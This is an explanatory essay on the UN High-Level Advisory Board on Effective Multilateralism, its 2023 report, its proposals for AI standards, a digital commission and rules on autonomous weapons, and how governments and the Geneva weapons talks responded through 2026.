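# The UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism and its proposals for governing AI

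## What was the Board, and how was its report received?

The High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism (the Board) was a group of twelve people whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in March 2022 to advise governments on improving international cooperation. Multilateralism means cooperation among many states through shared rules and institutions, above all the UN. Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, co-chaired the group. Its only report, *A Breakthrough for People and Planet*, came out on 18 April 2023. Most of it deals with the environment, finance and security. The Board also asked governments to start work on common global standards for AI, more than two years before the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on the subject. The UN's High-level Advisory Body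 on Artificial Intelligence, which started in October 2023 and had 39 members, was a separate group.

### From an anniversary declaration to a board

In 2020, as the UN turned seventy-five, its member states adopted a declaration with twelve commitments and asked Guterres for recommendations on how to advance "our common agenda". He responded with the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* (2021). Writing during the COVID-19 pandemic, he told governments they faced "a breakdown or a breakthrough". The Board later took the title of its report almost word for word from his report.

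Guterres proposed a Summit of the Future, where leaders would agree on reforms, as well as a Global Digital Compact, a new agenda for peace and a UN envoy for future generations. He also announced a board "led by former Heads of State and Government". It would identify global public goods, which benefit everyone and which no state can manage alone, and propose better ways of governing them. Guterres had therefore already put forward in 2021 several of the ideas that the Board endorsed in 2023, which matters when judging the Board's influence.

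The United Nations press release *Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism*, which introduced the members, listed the fields that the Summit might take up: climate and sustainable development, the international financial system, peace, outer space, the digital space, major risks and the interests of future generations. It did not name AI. Under its terms of reference, the Board had two main tasks: to find the areas of common interest that most needed better governance, and to propose options that took account of existing institutions and law, gaps, urgency, and fairness in global decision-making. Guterres encouraged the members to build on the proposals in *Our Common Agenda* and wanted a report that governments could use in preparing the Summit.

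Governments did not have to accept or reply to the Board's recommendations, and only the member states would negotiate whatever the Summit adopted.

### The members and their earlier work

Both co-chairs had recently helped lead another inquiry. Johnson Sirleaf, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2011, co-chaired the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response in 2020 and 2021. That panel proposed a high-level council on health threats. The Board's report included a version of this idea, a pandemic threats council of heads of state that would broker information and policy options but have no governing role. Löfven, a former president of a Swedish metalworkers' union, co-chaired a commission on the future of work for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Employers' and workers' organizations help govern the ILO alongside states, and the Board cited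 this arrangement as a good example of how to bring companies into multilateral decisions.

The other members included Danilo Türk, president of Slovenia from 2007 to 2012, and Tharman Shanmugaratnam, then a senior minister in Singapore. Donald Kaberuka, a former finance minister of Rwanda, had run the African Development Bank, and Jayati Ghosh of India was a professor of economics. Xu Bu, a former Chinese ambassador, headed the China Institute of International Studies. Azza Karam of Egypt led the multi-religious organization Religions for Peace. Poonam Ghimire of Nepal was a climate activist, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, ran the think tank New America.

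Of the Board's members, Nanjala Nyabola and Ilona Szabó de Carvalho had the backgrounds closest to digital policy. Nyabola, a Kenyan writer on technology and politics, directed a digital-rights project. Szabó de Carvalho had founded the Igarapé Institute in Brazil, which works on digital and climate security. The official biographies don't identify any member as an AI researcher.

The report also drew on other members' projects. The Board cited an essay that Slaughter co-wrote in support of "impact hubs", a paper from Szabó de Carvalho's institute on giving cities a role in treaties, and a commission on water that Tharman co-chaired. The co-chairs acknowledged that many of the recommendations "reflect years of effort" by the networks they had consulted. The Board largely selected and combined existing ideas, broadly in line with its terms of reference.

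### A year of consultation

The Board's members first met in person in New York on 27 and 28 April 2022. In their *First Public Statement of Co-Chairs*, Johnson Sirleaf and Löfven said digital advances might serve humanity or "drive even greater inequality". They expected the Summit of the Future to take place in 2023, but governments later postponed it to September 2024.

Over the next year the Board met hundreds of people from governments, companies, civil society and youth groups. It also held a public consultation, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations. On 10 February 2023 the co-chairs published a preview of their conclusions, *Six Transformational Shifts in Global Governance* (Johnson-Sirleaf and Löfven, 2023). It mentioned AI once, in a list of risks that ran from climate change to organized crime. The co-chairs were due to brief member states four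 days later at the invitation of Germany and Namibia, which steered the preparations for the Summit as its "co-facilitators". The preview began with collective security and ended with inclusion, but the report in April opened with inclusion. This fits the co-chairs' remark that inclusion had been the "loudest and clearest call" in their consultations.

The United Nations University Centre for Policy Research (UNU-CPR) served as the Board's secretariat, under David Passarelli and Adam Day. According to the university's project page, *High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023), UNU-CPR did the substantive research and drafted the report, at the request of Guterres's executive office and in close contact with it.

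The Board also thanked that office as one of its twelve donors and supporters. The others included the foreign ministries of Sweden and Switzerland, the Global Challenges Foundation, Robert Bosch Stiftung, the United Nations Foundation, the Stimson Center and the UN office of the Baha'i International Community. The Board did not say which gave money and which gave help in kind. UN documents call the Board independent, and its advice was issued under the members' names. But the office that had appointed them remained closely involved in the drafting, so the report's close fit with Guterres's agenda is unsurprising.

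### Six shifts, and a small place for AI

The Board arranged its proposals as six "shifts":

1. **Trust:** a larger role for women, young people, civil society, cities and companies, and fewer decisions that need unanimity.
2. **Planet and people:** a pact on climate, biodiversity and pollution, and clean energy for all.
3. **Finance:** changes to development banks, debt relief, taxation and the governance of the World Bank and International Monetary Fund.
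4. **Digital and data governance:** a new global commission and common principles for handling data.
5. **Peace:** reform of the Security Council, stronger regional security and nuclear disarmament.
6. **Anticipatory action:** better preparation for climate-related insecurity, pandemics, biological weapons, new technologies and organized crime.

The report makes twenty-six numbered recommendations under these headings. Only one, the third under the sixth shift, is mainly about AI, including its use in weapons. It takes up less than two pages of a main text of about sixty. By comparison, finance has seven recommendations, and the Board added two annexes on the environment. The report mentions AI more briefly elsewhere. The Board wanted a new definition of collective security to acknowledge the risks of AI, and it suggested that talks on AI standards could take place in the digital commission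 from the fourth shift.

### Governments' first reactions

On the day of publication, the co-facilitators invited responses to the report. Civil society and other groups would meet online on the morning of 27 April, with two minutes for each speaker, according to the United Nations' *Invitation to informal consultations for representatives of major groups and other stakeholders* (2023). Governments would follow that afternoon and the next morning. In the United Nations' *Invitation to Member States to informal consultations* (2023), the co-facilitators asked which recommendations deserved further discussion before the Summit and which could speed up work already in progress.

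The European Union, Slovenia and New Zealand praised the report in terms that did not commit them to any particular proposal. Two days after the launch, the EU's ambassador, Skoog (2023), in *EU Statement*, credited the Board with "new ideas for action" on gaps in global governance, including the digital space and data. Slovenia's ambassador, Malovrh (2023), called the report well balanced and took pride in Türk's part in it. He also asked the Board how to include marginalized groups better and how to measure whether multilateralism works, two questions the report had not settled for him. For New Zealand, Schwalger, in *Informal Consultations on the Summit of the Future*, welcomed a thoughtful package "or, at a minimum, a menu of options", and added that "we won't all love everything".

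The resistance came from the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together at the UN. On 20 April its chair, the Cuban ambassador Pedroso Cuesta, said the Board's report could inform the talks, but nothing in it would enter the Summit's agreement unless member states agreed (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2023). A week later his colleague de Armas García objected that the Board had taken months to write a report full of new concepts, while governments had been given a few days to form a view. She wanted such meetings treated as "briefings rather than consultations" (*Statement on behalf of Group of 77 and China*, 2023).

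The complaint about time was fair, because nine days is little for a large bloc that must consult its members' governments before taking a common position. But the bloc was also defending a principle. De Armas García insisted that the UN's decisions must keep their "intergovernmental character", whereas the Board wanted more seats for companies, cities and civil society. The two sides were much closer on money. The Group of 77 called for a thorough restructuring of international finance, and the Board had proposed major changes in how the World Bank and International Monetary Fund are run. The dispute was mainly over who would make decisions, and it applied directly to the Board's digital proposals, since its proposed commission would admit members other than states.

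None of these statements mentioned AI, though a line in the Group of 77's position paper referred to challenges from "new and emerging technologies".

### Who gets a seat at the table

Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, welcomed much of the report and thought the call for more majority voting "spot on". But its director, Andreas Bummel, found a "critical gap" because the Board had offered companies a place in multilateral decisions while overlooking citizens and their elected representatives. During the Board's consultations, a campaign backed by more than 200 organizations had proposed a UN parliamentary assembly, a high-level envoy for civil society and a way for citizens to put items before the UN. John Vlasto of the World Federalist Movement pointed out that the Board had not mentioned a world parliament, even though parliaments are the usual means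 of making government representative and accountable, two of the Board's ten principles.

The Board defended including companies on the grounds that a few large firms already influence international talks without being held to account, and that treaties binding only states leave those firms without obligations. It conceded in an endnote that companies could gain too much control, citing fossil fuel producers that had obstructed progress on renewable energy. Still, it judged "careful inclusion and obligation" more effective than exclusion. This is a reasonable case for binding companies to rules, but it does not answer Bummel's point, because it gives no reason for firms to have a formal route into global decisions when voters and parliaments have none.

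Democracy Without Borders also noted that the Board had promised to publish the full range of proposals it received on its website but had not yet done so. The United Nations University later gave an email address for people who wanted to see the submissions. Outsiders therefore could not easily check which ideas the Board had received and set aside.

Other groups emphasized the causes they had worked for. The Global Taskforce's *The UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism recommends a special status* (2023), from a network of local governments, highlighted the formal status that the Board wanted for cities and regions. The Baha'i International Community (2023) praised the report but also called for a global tax body and a conference to review the whole UN Charter, whereas the Board had suggested one focused on the Security Council. Some of the most favorable responses came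 from organizations with a stake in the project, so they are weak evidence of wider support. The Baha'i International Community was one of the Board's supporters, as was the Global Challenges Foundation, which published *UN Advisory Board urges global action to tackle crisis* (2023). Slaughter ran New America, the think tank that published *UN High-Level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism* (2023).

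The Board also expected critics to call its plans unrealistic. Russia had invaded Ukraine a few weeks before the members were appointed, and military spending was rising. The Board admitted that its vision of collective security "may seem paradoxical" at such a time, and that a date for abolishing nuclear weapons might look out of reach. It replied that states had to cooperate "because humanity cannot afford not to". Löfven made the same case at the launch, telling UN News that geopolitical tensions "must not stand in the way" (*UN advisory board charts fresh path to better global governance*).

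Governments can accept this argument about need and still refuse the terms. The Board's practical remedy was to replace unanimity with qualified majorities, so that a few states could no longer block the rest. But the states that benefit from a veto would often have to agree to give it up. The Conference on Disarmament, one of the bodies the Board wanted to change this way, decides by consensus, so a single member could block the new voting rule.

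## What did the report propose for AI and digital technology?

The Board asked governments to agree on a timetable for writing common global standards for AI, and left the content of the standards to later talks. It did not ask any state to give up a veto on AI. The commission that was supposed to host the talks comes from a separate chapter, on digital and data governance. The Board also submitted that chapter separately to a UN expert group on e-commerce in May 2023, as *Shift Four* (2023).

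### The diagnosis

The Board warned that the unregulated growth of transformative AI posed "massive – even existential – risks". It gave no argument or source for this and did not define "transformative", a word that AI researchers usually keep for systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It then turned to the AI rules that countries and regions were already writing, and found five problems with them:

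1. **Fragmentation:** standards and approaches differed seriously between regions.
2. **Exclusion:** low- and middle-income countries had little real part in the work, which could widen the technological gap.
3. **Slowness:** the international system had fallen far behind the private sector.
4. **Dual use:** states and armed groups could turn the same technology to military ends.
5. **Silos:** officials often dealt with development and climate goals without considering what new technologies meant for peace and security.

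This list does not fit the warning very well. Governments could end the fragmentation and exclusion and still have the same weak rules everywhere. Slowness and dual use are more relevant to catastrophe, but dual use is a property of the technology, not a fault in its oversight.

### From a timetable to common standards

The Board wanted the Summit of the Future to commit to agreeing on a timeline for a "global architecture for AI design, development, and use", but suggested no dates itself. The UN would then convene a series of dialogues between governments, companies and civil society through a new Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization. A Scientific Advisory Board, which Guterres was already planning, could report regularly on how AI was changing. The aim was to produce definitions and standards "for identifying and mitigating global AI risks".

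The Board pointed to two existing sources that negotiators could start from: the technical standards of a joint committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organizations, and the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's 193 member states adopted in November 2021. New standards would then strengthen safety and responsibility among "AI practitioners", a term the Board defined to include regulators and funders as well as developers.

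Last, the process "could also be linked to a fund" for research and preparedness on existential risks. This optional fund is the only part of the plan that deals with the existential risks in the opening warning.

### The Digitalization Commission

The Board argued that no single forum set the agenda for digital governance or coordinated it, and that nobody collected reliable information on the benefits and harms of digital technology. The Digitalization Commission would take on both jobs. The Board suggested that it have four "competencies": human rights in the digital age, the governance of data, inclusive and sustainable digitalization (including internet access for the 2.7 billion people still offline), and a "knowledge function".

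Under the knowledge function, the Commission would publish regular assessments of what scientists and economists knew about digital development. It would also define and measure digital harms and set out options for fair and safe participation. The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. The Board thought a climate movement would be "inconceivable" without the IPCC's reports.

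AI is not one of the four competencies. The main text of the digital chapter does not mention AI, and only an endnote lists it among the newer digital technologies. The Board gave the Commission its AI role in the other chapter but did not revise the description of its duties. A body set up on those terms would have had to fit the risks of advanced AI into duties that covered issues such as privacy and broadband.

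The Commission would also have included civil society and companies, going beyond "State-only membership". As a precedent for a body that sets norms, the Board cited the UN Commission on the Status of Women, which helped bring about the main treaty on discrimination against women. But only governments are members of that commission and of the IPCC, even though the Board called the IPCC process "multi-stakeholder". Neither is evidence that states will follow norms that companies helped write. The mixed bodies the Board cited had much smaller jobs. One, an advisory committee on urbanization with seven member states and representatives of local government, industry and others, helped shape a single General Assembly meeting.

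The mixed model itself also drew criticism. The Board thought the Commission might absorb the work of the Internet Governance Forum, the UN's annual open meeting on internet policy. In a critique of that meeting, Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors the UN, argued that this style of participation had produced a "legitimacy crisis" by bypassing democratic accountability, and that large technology companies already had considerable power to set the agenda.

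The Board left the division of power to a task force of governments and other groups. Governments would support its creation through the Global Digital Compact, which they were due to negotiate for the Summit. The task force would then write the Commission's terms of reference, including who made which decisions, by the 2025 meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, another annual UN gathering. The Board reasoned that the Commission's tasks should be settled before its design. This is sensible, but it meant asking governments to back the Commission before they knew whether companies could vote in it. It also meant that the Commission could hardly have hosted talks on AI before 2025.

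### Two proposals for data

The Global Data Compact, which is distinct from the Global Digital Compact, would be a set of principles for handling data. The Board wanted governments to launch an "International Decade for Data", appoint a mixed group to draft the principles, and adopt them before the end of 2030. The principles would give people and businesses more control over data about them and make it easier for states and the UN to share data. The compact would not be legally binding, like the UN migration compact on which the Board modeled it, but it might later become the basis for a treaty.

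The data impact hub was narrower and meant for emergencies. Public bodies and companies would commit in advance to share certain data under agreed safeguards, so that the UN would not have to negotiate access during a pandemic or disaster. The Board called these participants "data first responders". It did not connect the hub or the compact to the data that companies use to train AI.

### Networks instead of an agency

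The Board proposed a forum rather than a regulator because it did not believe that the future of global governance lay in "heavy, bureaucratic bodies with endless time horizons and bulky mandates". It wanted a "connective tissue" that would link knowledge about a risk to whoever was best placed to deal with it, and that later generations could change.

In September 2023 UNU-CPR, which had drafted the Board's report, published three follow-up papers that bear on this choice. They are therefore not independent reviews, but they are fairly frank about the difficulties. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, supported the Board's worry about slow institutions. They noted that the UN's civil aviation agency takes about two years on average to adopt a new standard, long enough for a leading AI model to become outdated.

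A network, however, can only do what its members can do. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence* (Fournier-Tombs, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) found that only a handful of countries had started work on laws specific to AI, so there were few regulators to connect in 2023.

The Board's report mentions an international AI agency only in endnote 197. The note records a suggestion by Jason Hausenloy (spelled "Housenloy" in the report), a student at United World College South East Asia, that such an agency could eventually oversee and monitor AI norms. The Board did not say whether it agreed. By June 2023, the idea had much better-known supporters. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and Guterres had echoed him.

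Hausenloy went on to research a possible agency at UNU-CPR, according to his United Nations University profile. He was more cautious in the September paper, which he wrote with Claire Dennis. The two concluded that the UN could not copy any existing institution. Inspectors need agreed standards, and AI had none. The IAEA also deals with states, whereas companies build the leading AI models. They recommended that the UN build norms and consensus first, perhaps through a smaller version of the IPCC, and leave binding rules for later. For the short term, this is close to what the Board proposed. The agency was still an open question in 2024, when the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* included a section headed "An international AI agency?"

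### Would the Commission have added to the clutter?

The Board wrote that the Digitalization Commission would "focus existing efforts" by consolidating the work of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the UN's development program, trade and development body, and human rights office. It did not want to add an institution to "an already cluttered landscape".

Many organizations were involved in AI governance. *Addressing the Challenges of Creating a Global AI Architecture* (Ndior, 2023) named eight international organizations that were helping to shape AI law, including UNESCO and the World Bank Group, and did not claim that the list was complete. The ITU's AI for Good program alone brought together about forty institutions. The UN AI Advisory Body later counted hundreds of AI guides and frameworks, none of them truly global.

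The Board did not name any body that should close, and it raised only one possible merger, with the Internet Governance Forum. The ITU has its own treaty and its own assembly of member states, so a new commission could not have made it hand over any work. UNESCO and the ITU also already co-chaired a UN coordinating group for AI. The same chapter called for a task force, a drafting group for the data principles, a data hub and a network of responders. The task force and the drafting group would presumably have been temporary, but the plan would still have added more bodies than it removed.

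Guterres's own 2023 proposal for a Digital Cooperation Forum had the same weakness. At that year's Internet Governance Forum, the researcher Nandini Chami complained that the relationship between the two forums was unclear, according to Digital Watch's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice*.

The better argument for the Commission was its breadth. Ndior liked that it would be lighter than a full international organization and would not specialize too narrowly in AI. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues added that one body for all digital technology could also take up quantum computing, or computer chips with living neurons on them, when those started to cause problems. Governments might then avoid creating a new institution for every new technology. But AI would have to compete for attention with everything else on the agenda, most of which was changing more slowly.

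### Which AI systems would count as a global risk?

Suppose a company's own tests suggest that a general-purpose model it trained could help someone design a dangerous virus. The Board's plan leaves unclear who would decide whether this was a global risk.

The Summit would only have promised a timetable. The Scientific Advisory Board could have reported that such models existed, but it had no power to classify them. The definition would have come from dialogues in the Digitalization Commission, and the company that built the model might have been a member. Nobody had written the terms of reference that would have determined whether the company could vote on the definition. The High-Level Advisory Board also gave no one the job of applying the definition to a particular model, or the right to see the company's test results.

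Fournier-Tombs and colleagues added some detail. After a workshop in July 2023 with more than thirty academics and UN officials, they analyzed the civil aviation agency, the IPCC and the IAEA and listed thirteen "building blocks" that a system for governing AI might borrow. A binding convention would set out principles, and working groups would keep revising more detailed standards under it. Scientists would assess AI every year or even more often, compared with every five to seven years for the climate. The system could also have a secretariat, a governing council and an assembly of all member states. The researchers did not insist on a new organization, but one with most of these components would closely resemble the heavy body that the Board wanted to avoid.

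They were clearer than the Board about the role of companies. Firms and civil society groups could contribute to meetings, but only states would vote, because governments, unlike companies, answer to their citizens.

The board did not define "high-risk" and left that to whichever body ended up in charge. It described the European Commission's 2021 draft AI law as a possible model. The draft sorted AI by how people use it and listed eight high-risk areas, such as policing, education and employment. The board also reported an objection from feminist and other civil society groups, who argued that a use that is merely risky for most people may be unacceptable for a marginalized group.

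Hausenloy and Dennis focused on what a model can do. They wanted the UN to concentrate on foundation models, which developers train on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks, and especially on the most advanced ones. They admitted that there was no agreed way to identify the most advanced models. Regulators sometimes use the amount of computing power used in training because they can measure it, but it becomes a worse guide as algorithms get more efficient. Hausenloy and Dennis suggested using an impartial third party for disputed cases.

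The choice of method affects which systems count as risky. A simple facial recognition program used by the police would be high-risk under the European draft, but would be of little interest to someone looking for the most capable models. The general-purpose model in the example could concern Hausenloy and Dennis before anyone had used it. The Board's phrase "global AI risks" could cover both systems or only one.

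### Enforcement, money and consent

One of the Board's ten principles of effective multilateralism calls for "common, enforceable rules that cannot be broken with impunity by any actor". The AI recommendation includes no means of enforcement.

Ndior, who also co-wrote the paper on building blocks, explained that a strong enforcement mechanism would do the most to make developers follow the rules, but would also meet the most resistance from states and might keep them from joining. Ndior thought it would be easier to agree on regular reports from governments and companies, like those used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the IAEA and the UN's human rights committees. Independent experts could also look into complaints. Many governments would probably have accepted no more than that in 2023. The IAEA is an awkward example, though, because its inspectors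 can check what states report. For AI, Hausenloy and Dennis considered inspections of the hardware in data centers, but warned that countries might not readily give access.

Hausenloy and Dennis suggested leaving penalties to national governments. The UN would write guidelines, and states would use their own laws to fine companies in proportion to their revenue, block illegal services or cut off repeat offenders from advanced chips. Enforcement would fall to governments that have power over the companies, but it would depend on their willingness to punish companies they may want to succeed.

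The Board also did not say how large the fund for existential risk should be, who would pay into it or who would run it. The knowledge function need not have cost much, judging by the IPCC, whose proposed budget for 2022 Hausenloy and Dennis put at about $6 million. Testing the most advanced models would have cost more. Hausenloy and Dennis cited a forecast that worldwide investment in AI would reach $154 billion in 2023, and an estimate that only about a hundred researchers worked full time on AI safety. The UN would have had to compete with companies and national governments for those researchers.

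The largest gap in the AI recommendation is that the Board did not mention the United States or China, or explain why either would accept standards written in a UN commission. Hausenloy and Dennis made both countries' participation a priority. They expected the United States to prefer strengthening its own regulators before submitting to international ones, and they acknowledged that an agreement among a few countries could cover most advanced AI. In the UN's favor, they pointed out that most of its members have no stake in the success of the leading AI companies, so they are freer to pressure those companies.

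Ndior was more concerned about the countries of the Global South, which might turn to regional arrangements if the Commission left them out. The Board had considered this problem, listing exclusion second in its diagnosis, but it had much less to offer on the states where the leading companies are based. Majority voting, its usual remedy for deadlock, would not have helped, because a majority cannot make a state join a commission or open its companies' laboratories. Three years later, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a research paper from the think tank Chatham House, still described cooperation on AI as apparently "near impossible" and argued that it might take a crisis to make rapid progress politically feasible.

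## What did it propose for AI in weapons and security, and what came of it?

The Board was more specific about weapons than about civilian AI. It named the forum where talks on autonomous weapons had stalled and another that could take them over, and it suggested a worldwide ban on nuclear launches without human control.

Guterres had offered little detail on peace and security in *Our Common Agenda*, as Richard Gowan (2023) pointed out in *The Future of Multilateralism*, so the Board had more room to add ideas of its own. Gowan, then UN director at the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organization, thought the Board had deliberately proposed both large reforms that governments were unlikely to accept soon and smaller ones that they might.

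### A wider definition of security

The founders of the UN wrote its Charter mainly to stop states from attacking one another. The Board wanted the Summit of the Future to adopt a broader definition of collective security, the idea that countries are safe only when all of them are. The definition would cover environmental damage, organized crime and inequality as well as war, and would acknowledge the risks of AI and cyberweapons. The Board hoped that governments would then gradually move money from their armed forces to prevention. It did not explain what governments would have to do differently once the definition included AI.

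Gowan counted the definition among the idealistic proposals. China and Russia were already arguing that the UN should not treat climate change as a security matter, although about two-thirds of its members wanted it to. Two permanent members of the Security Council therefore opposed the definition, which also covered AI, for reasons unrelated to AI. Governments did not adopt it in the Pact for the Future, the agreement they reached at the Summit. They could discuss AI without it, and Britain had already convened the Security Council's first meeting on the subject in July 2023, three months after the Board reported.

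### A platform for sharing information

The Board believed that a lack of common information was making states more suspicious of each other. Governments were making less use of existing arrangements for sharing information about their forces, which let disinformation spread more easily. The proposed Multi-Stakeholder Security Transparency Platform would bring together arms control bodies, arms registers, scientists and security experts. They would study arms flows and the risks of new technologies, counter disinformation and suggest ways to build confidence between rivals. The Board described the platform as a "connective node" for existing sources, not a replacement for them.

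This was one of the pragmatic ideas that Gowan thought might be feasible in a bad diplomatic climate, and he suggested that Guterres take it up. He also expected some governments to dismiss such ideas as a distraction from deeper reform.

If governments share less information because they trust each other less, a new platform will not have much more to work with. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, and the Board's endnotes include an article on amateur investigators who monitor weapons with publicly available tools. But a satellite picture that shows a missile silo can't show the software that lets a drone choose its own target, so the platform would have been least useful for the AI weapons that the Board worried about. Governments did not create the platform in the Pact.

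### Courts for digital threats

In the digital chapter, the Board asked governments to consider letting international courts act on digital threats to peace. It named the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, and the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states. These digital threats included state-sponsored disinformation, interference with another country's digital infrastructure, long internet shutdowns and cyberattacks. The Board argued that the UN's discussion groups on behavior in cyberspace were no longer enough, given the scale of the attacks.

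It did not say how to change the courts' powers, which would be very hard to do. The International Criminal Court can prosecute only genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. Adding a crime would require amending its treaty, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Amending the statute of the International Court of Justice follows the same process as amending the UN Charter. Gowan, discussing Security Council reform, explained that two-thirds of the UN's members must ratify a Charter amendment, including all five permanent members of the Council. Some of the states best able to carry out cyberattacks could therefore have blocked such an amendment.

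Prosecutors had the simpler option of using the International Criminal Court's existing treaty. Karim Khan, the court's prosecutor, wrote in 2023 that some cyberattacks could already amount to crimes under it. The Board's companion proposal, to train judges in digital disputes, was also easier because it needed money but no treaty, and earlier programs had already trained judges in environmental law.

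### A deadline for rules on autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons systems select and attack targets without further human action. For example, a soldier might send a drone over an area and let its software select which vehicle to hit. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

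The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explained. At a review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to negotiate a treaty. Russia, India and the United States were among those opposed, and the parties agreed only to keep talking. The following March, Russia blocked the agenda of the convention's expert group, which then had to meet informally.

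The Board called the forum deadlocked. It suggested that the Summit set a deadline for draft regulations there, after which the issue would go to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. However, the Board proposed no date and did not say what the rules should contain or whether they should be binding. It also overstated the progress so far. The main text mentions broad consensus on the need for human control, but in an endnote the Board called this "broad consensus on the regulation of LAWS", the usual abbreviation for these weapons.

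Moving a blocked treaty to the General Assembly can work. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference, and the Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. States could still refuse to join a treaty adopted this way, and Gowan doubted that the major powers would accept binding limits while competing to lead in new military technology.

Others had pressed for action well before the Board did. Guterres had called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2018, and the Board cited a news report of his appeal to the 2021 conference. In October 2022, Austria read a statement to the Assembly's disarmament committee on behalf of 70 states worried about these weapons. The Board cited a forthcoming article by the legal scholar Abhimanyu George Jain in support of the move to the Assembly.

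### A date from Guterres, but none from governments

Guterres supplied the details that the Board had left out. In *A New Agenda for Peace* (July 2023), he urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate other autonomous weapons. His proposal was a firmer version of his earlier position, so it is weak evidence that the Board influenced him.

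In the Pact for the Future of September 2024, governments dropped the date without setting another deadline and made no plan to move the talks. They promised to advance the discussions "with urgency" through the existing process and to develop an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The second phrase came from the deadlocked forum. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the convention's parties had used it in 2023 when they told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument. The Board had wanted the Summit to put pressure on the forum, but governments endorsed what the forum was already doing.

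The Pact is no stronger on other military uses of AI. Governments agreed to keep assessing the risks and possible opportunities, but did not accept any limits on these uses.

A Summit deadline for moving the talks out of Geneva was always going to be difficult to agree. Governments sought consensus on the Pact too, so a state that could block the Geneva talks could also resist the deadline.

### The General Assembly votes

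In December 2023, without waiting for a deadline to pass, the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views. A second resolution passed in 2024 by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and led to two days of consultations in New York in May 2025. Another passed in December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States voted against it, after supporting the 2023 resolution. In October 2026, 163 states backed the latest text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

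This is only half of what the Board proposed, because the Assembly has discussed the weapons alongside the convention's parties but has not taken over writing the rules. Support for a treaty is also smaller than the large majorities suggest, since a government can vote for more discussion without wanting to be bound. Halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026, 98 of the UN's 193 members supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. That is a majority, but 65 fewer than had voted for the resolution a month earlier.

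### The Geneva talks in 2026

The expert group made more progress than the Board might have expected. From 2024 its Dutch chair developed a "rolling text", a draft revised after each round of talks. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. Automated Decision Research found that more than 70 states held this view a year later.

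On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, a first step toward possible treaty talks, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said 128 countries had accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The states then had to decide what to do with the text. Before the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Guterres supported them in a video message. In 2023 he had wanted a treaty finished by 2026, but now he was only asking states to move toward negotiating one.

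Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026) in an interview for *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The delegates met informally all week.

Early on Saturday, 21 November, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Rauf said that Russia had also insisted on removing a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the result could be binding or optional rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant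 achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

The results seem more disappointing than encouraging, and they largely bear out the Board's diagnosis of the forum. In 2023 the parties told their experts to draft elements of an instrument without deciding its legal status. Three years later they had an agreed definition and a mandate for a whole instrument, but its legal status was still undecided and a single state could still block it.

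Its remedy is still available, but states could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. Rauf told Deen that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly willing to do this, perhaps through something like the "Oslo Process", in which a group of willing states negotiated the 2008 ban on cluster munitions by themselves. Russia, China and the United States never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and bind many armies, but probably not the ones developing the most advanced systems. Rauf thought the choice would depend on what the convention's parties achieve by 2028.

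The delay matters because these weapons already exist. Activists told ABC News that forces in some conflict zones had used drones able to strike targets independently, though not yet widely. But many of the drone attacks people cite in this debate, including those in Ukraine and Sudan, do not show that a machine chose the target.

None of these accounts of the 2026 talks credits the Board, and governments did not mention it in the Pact's passage on autonomous weapons. The campaign for a treaty began before the Board existed, and the same countries and organizations continued it afterward.

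### Human control of nuclear launches

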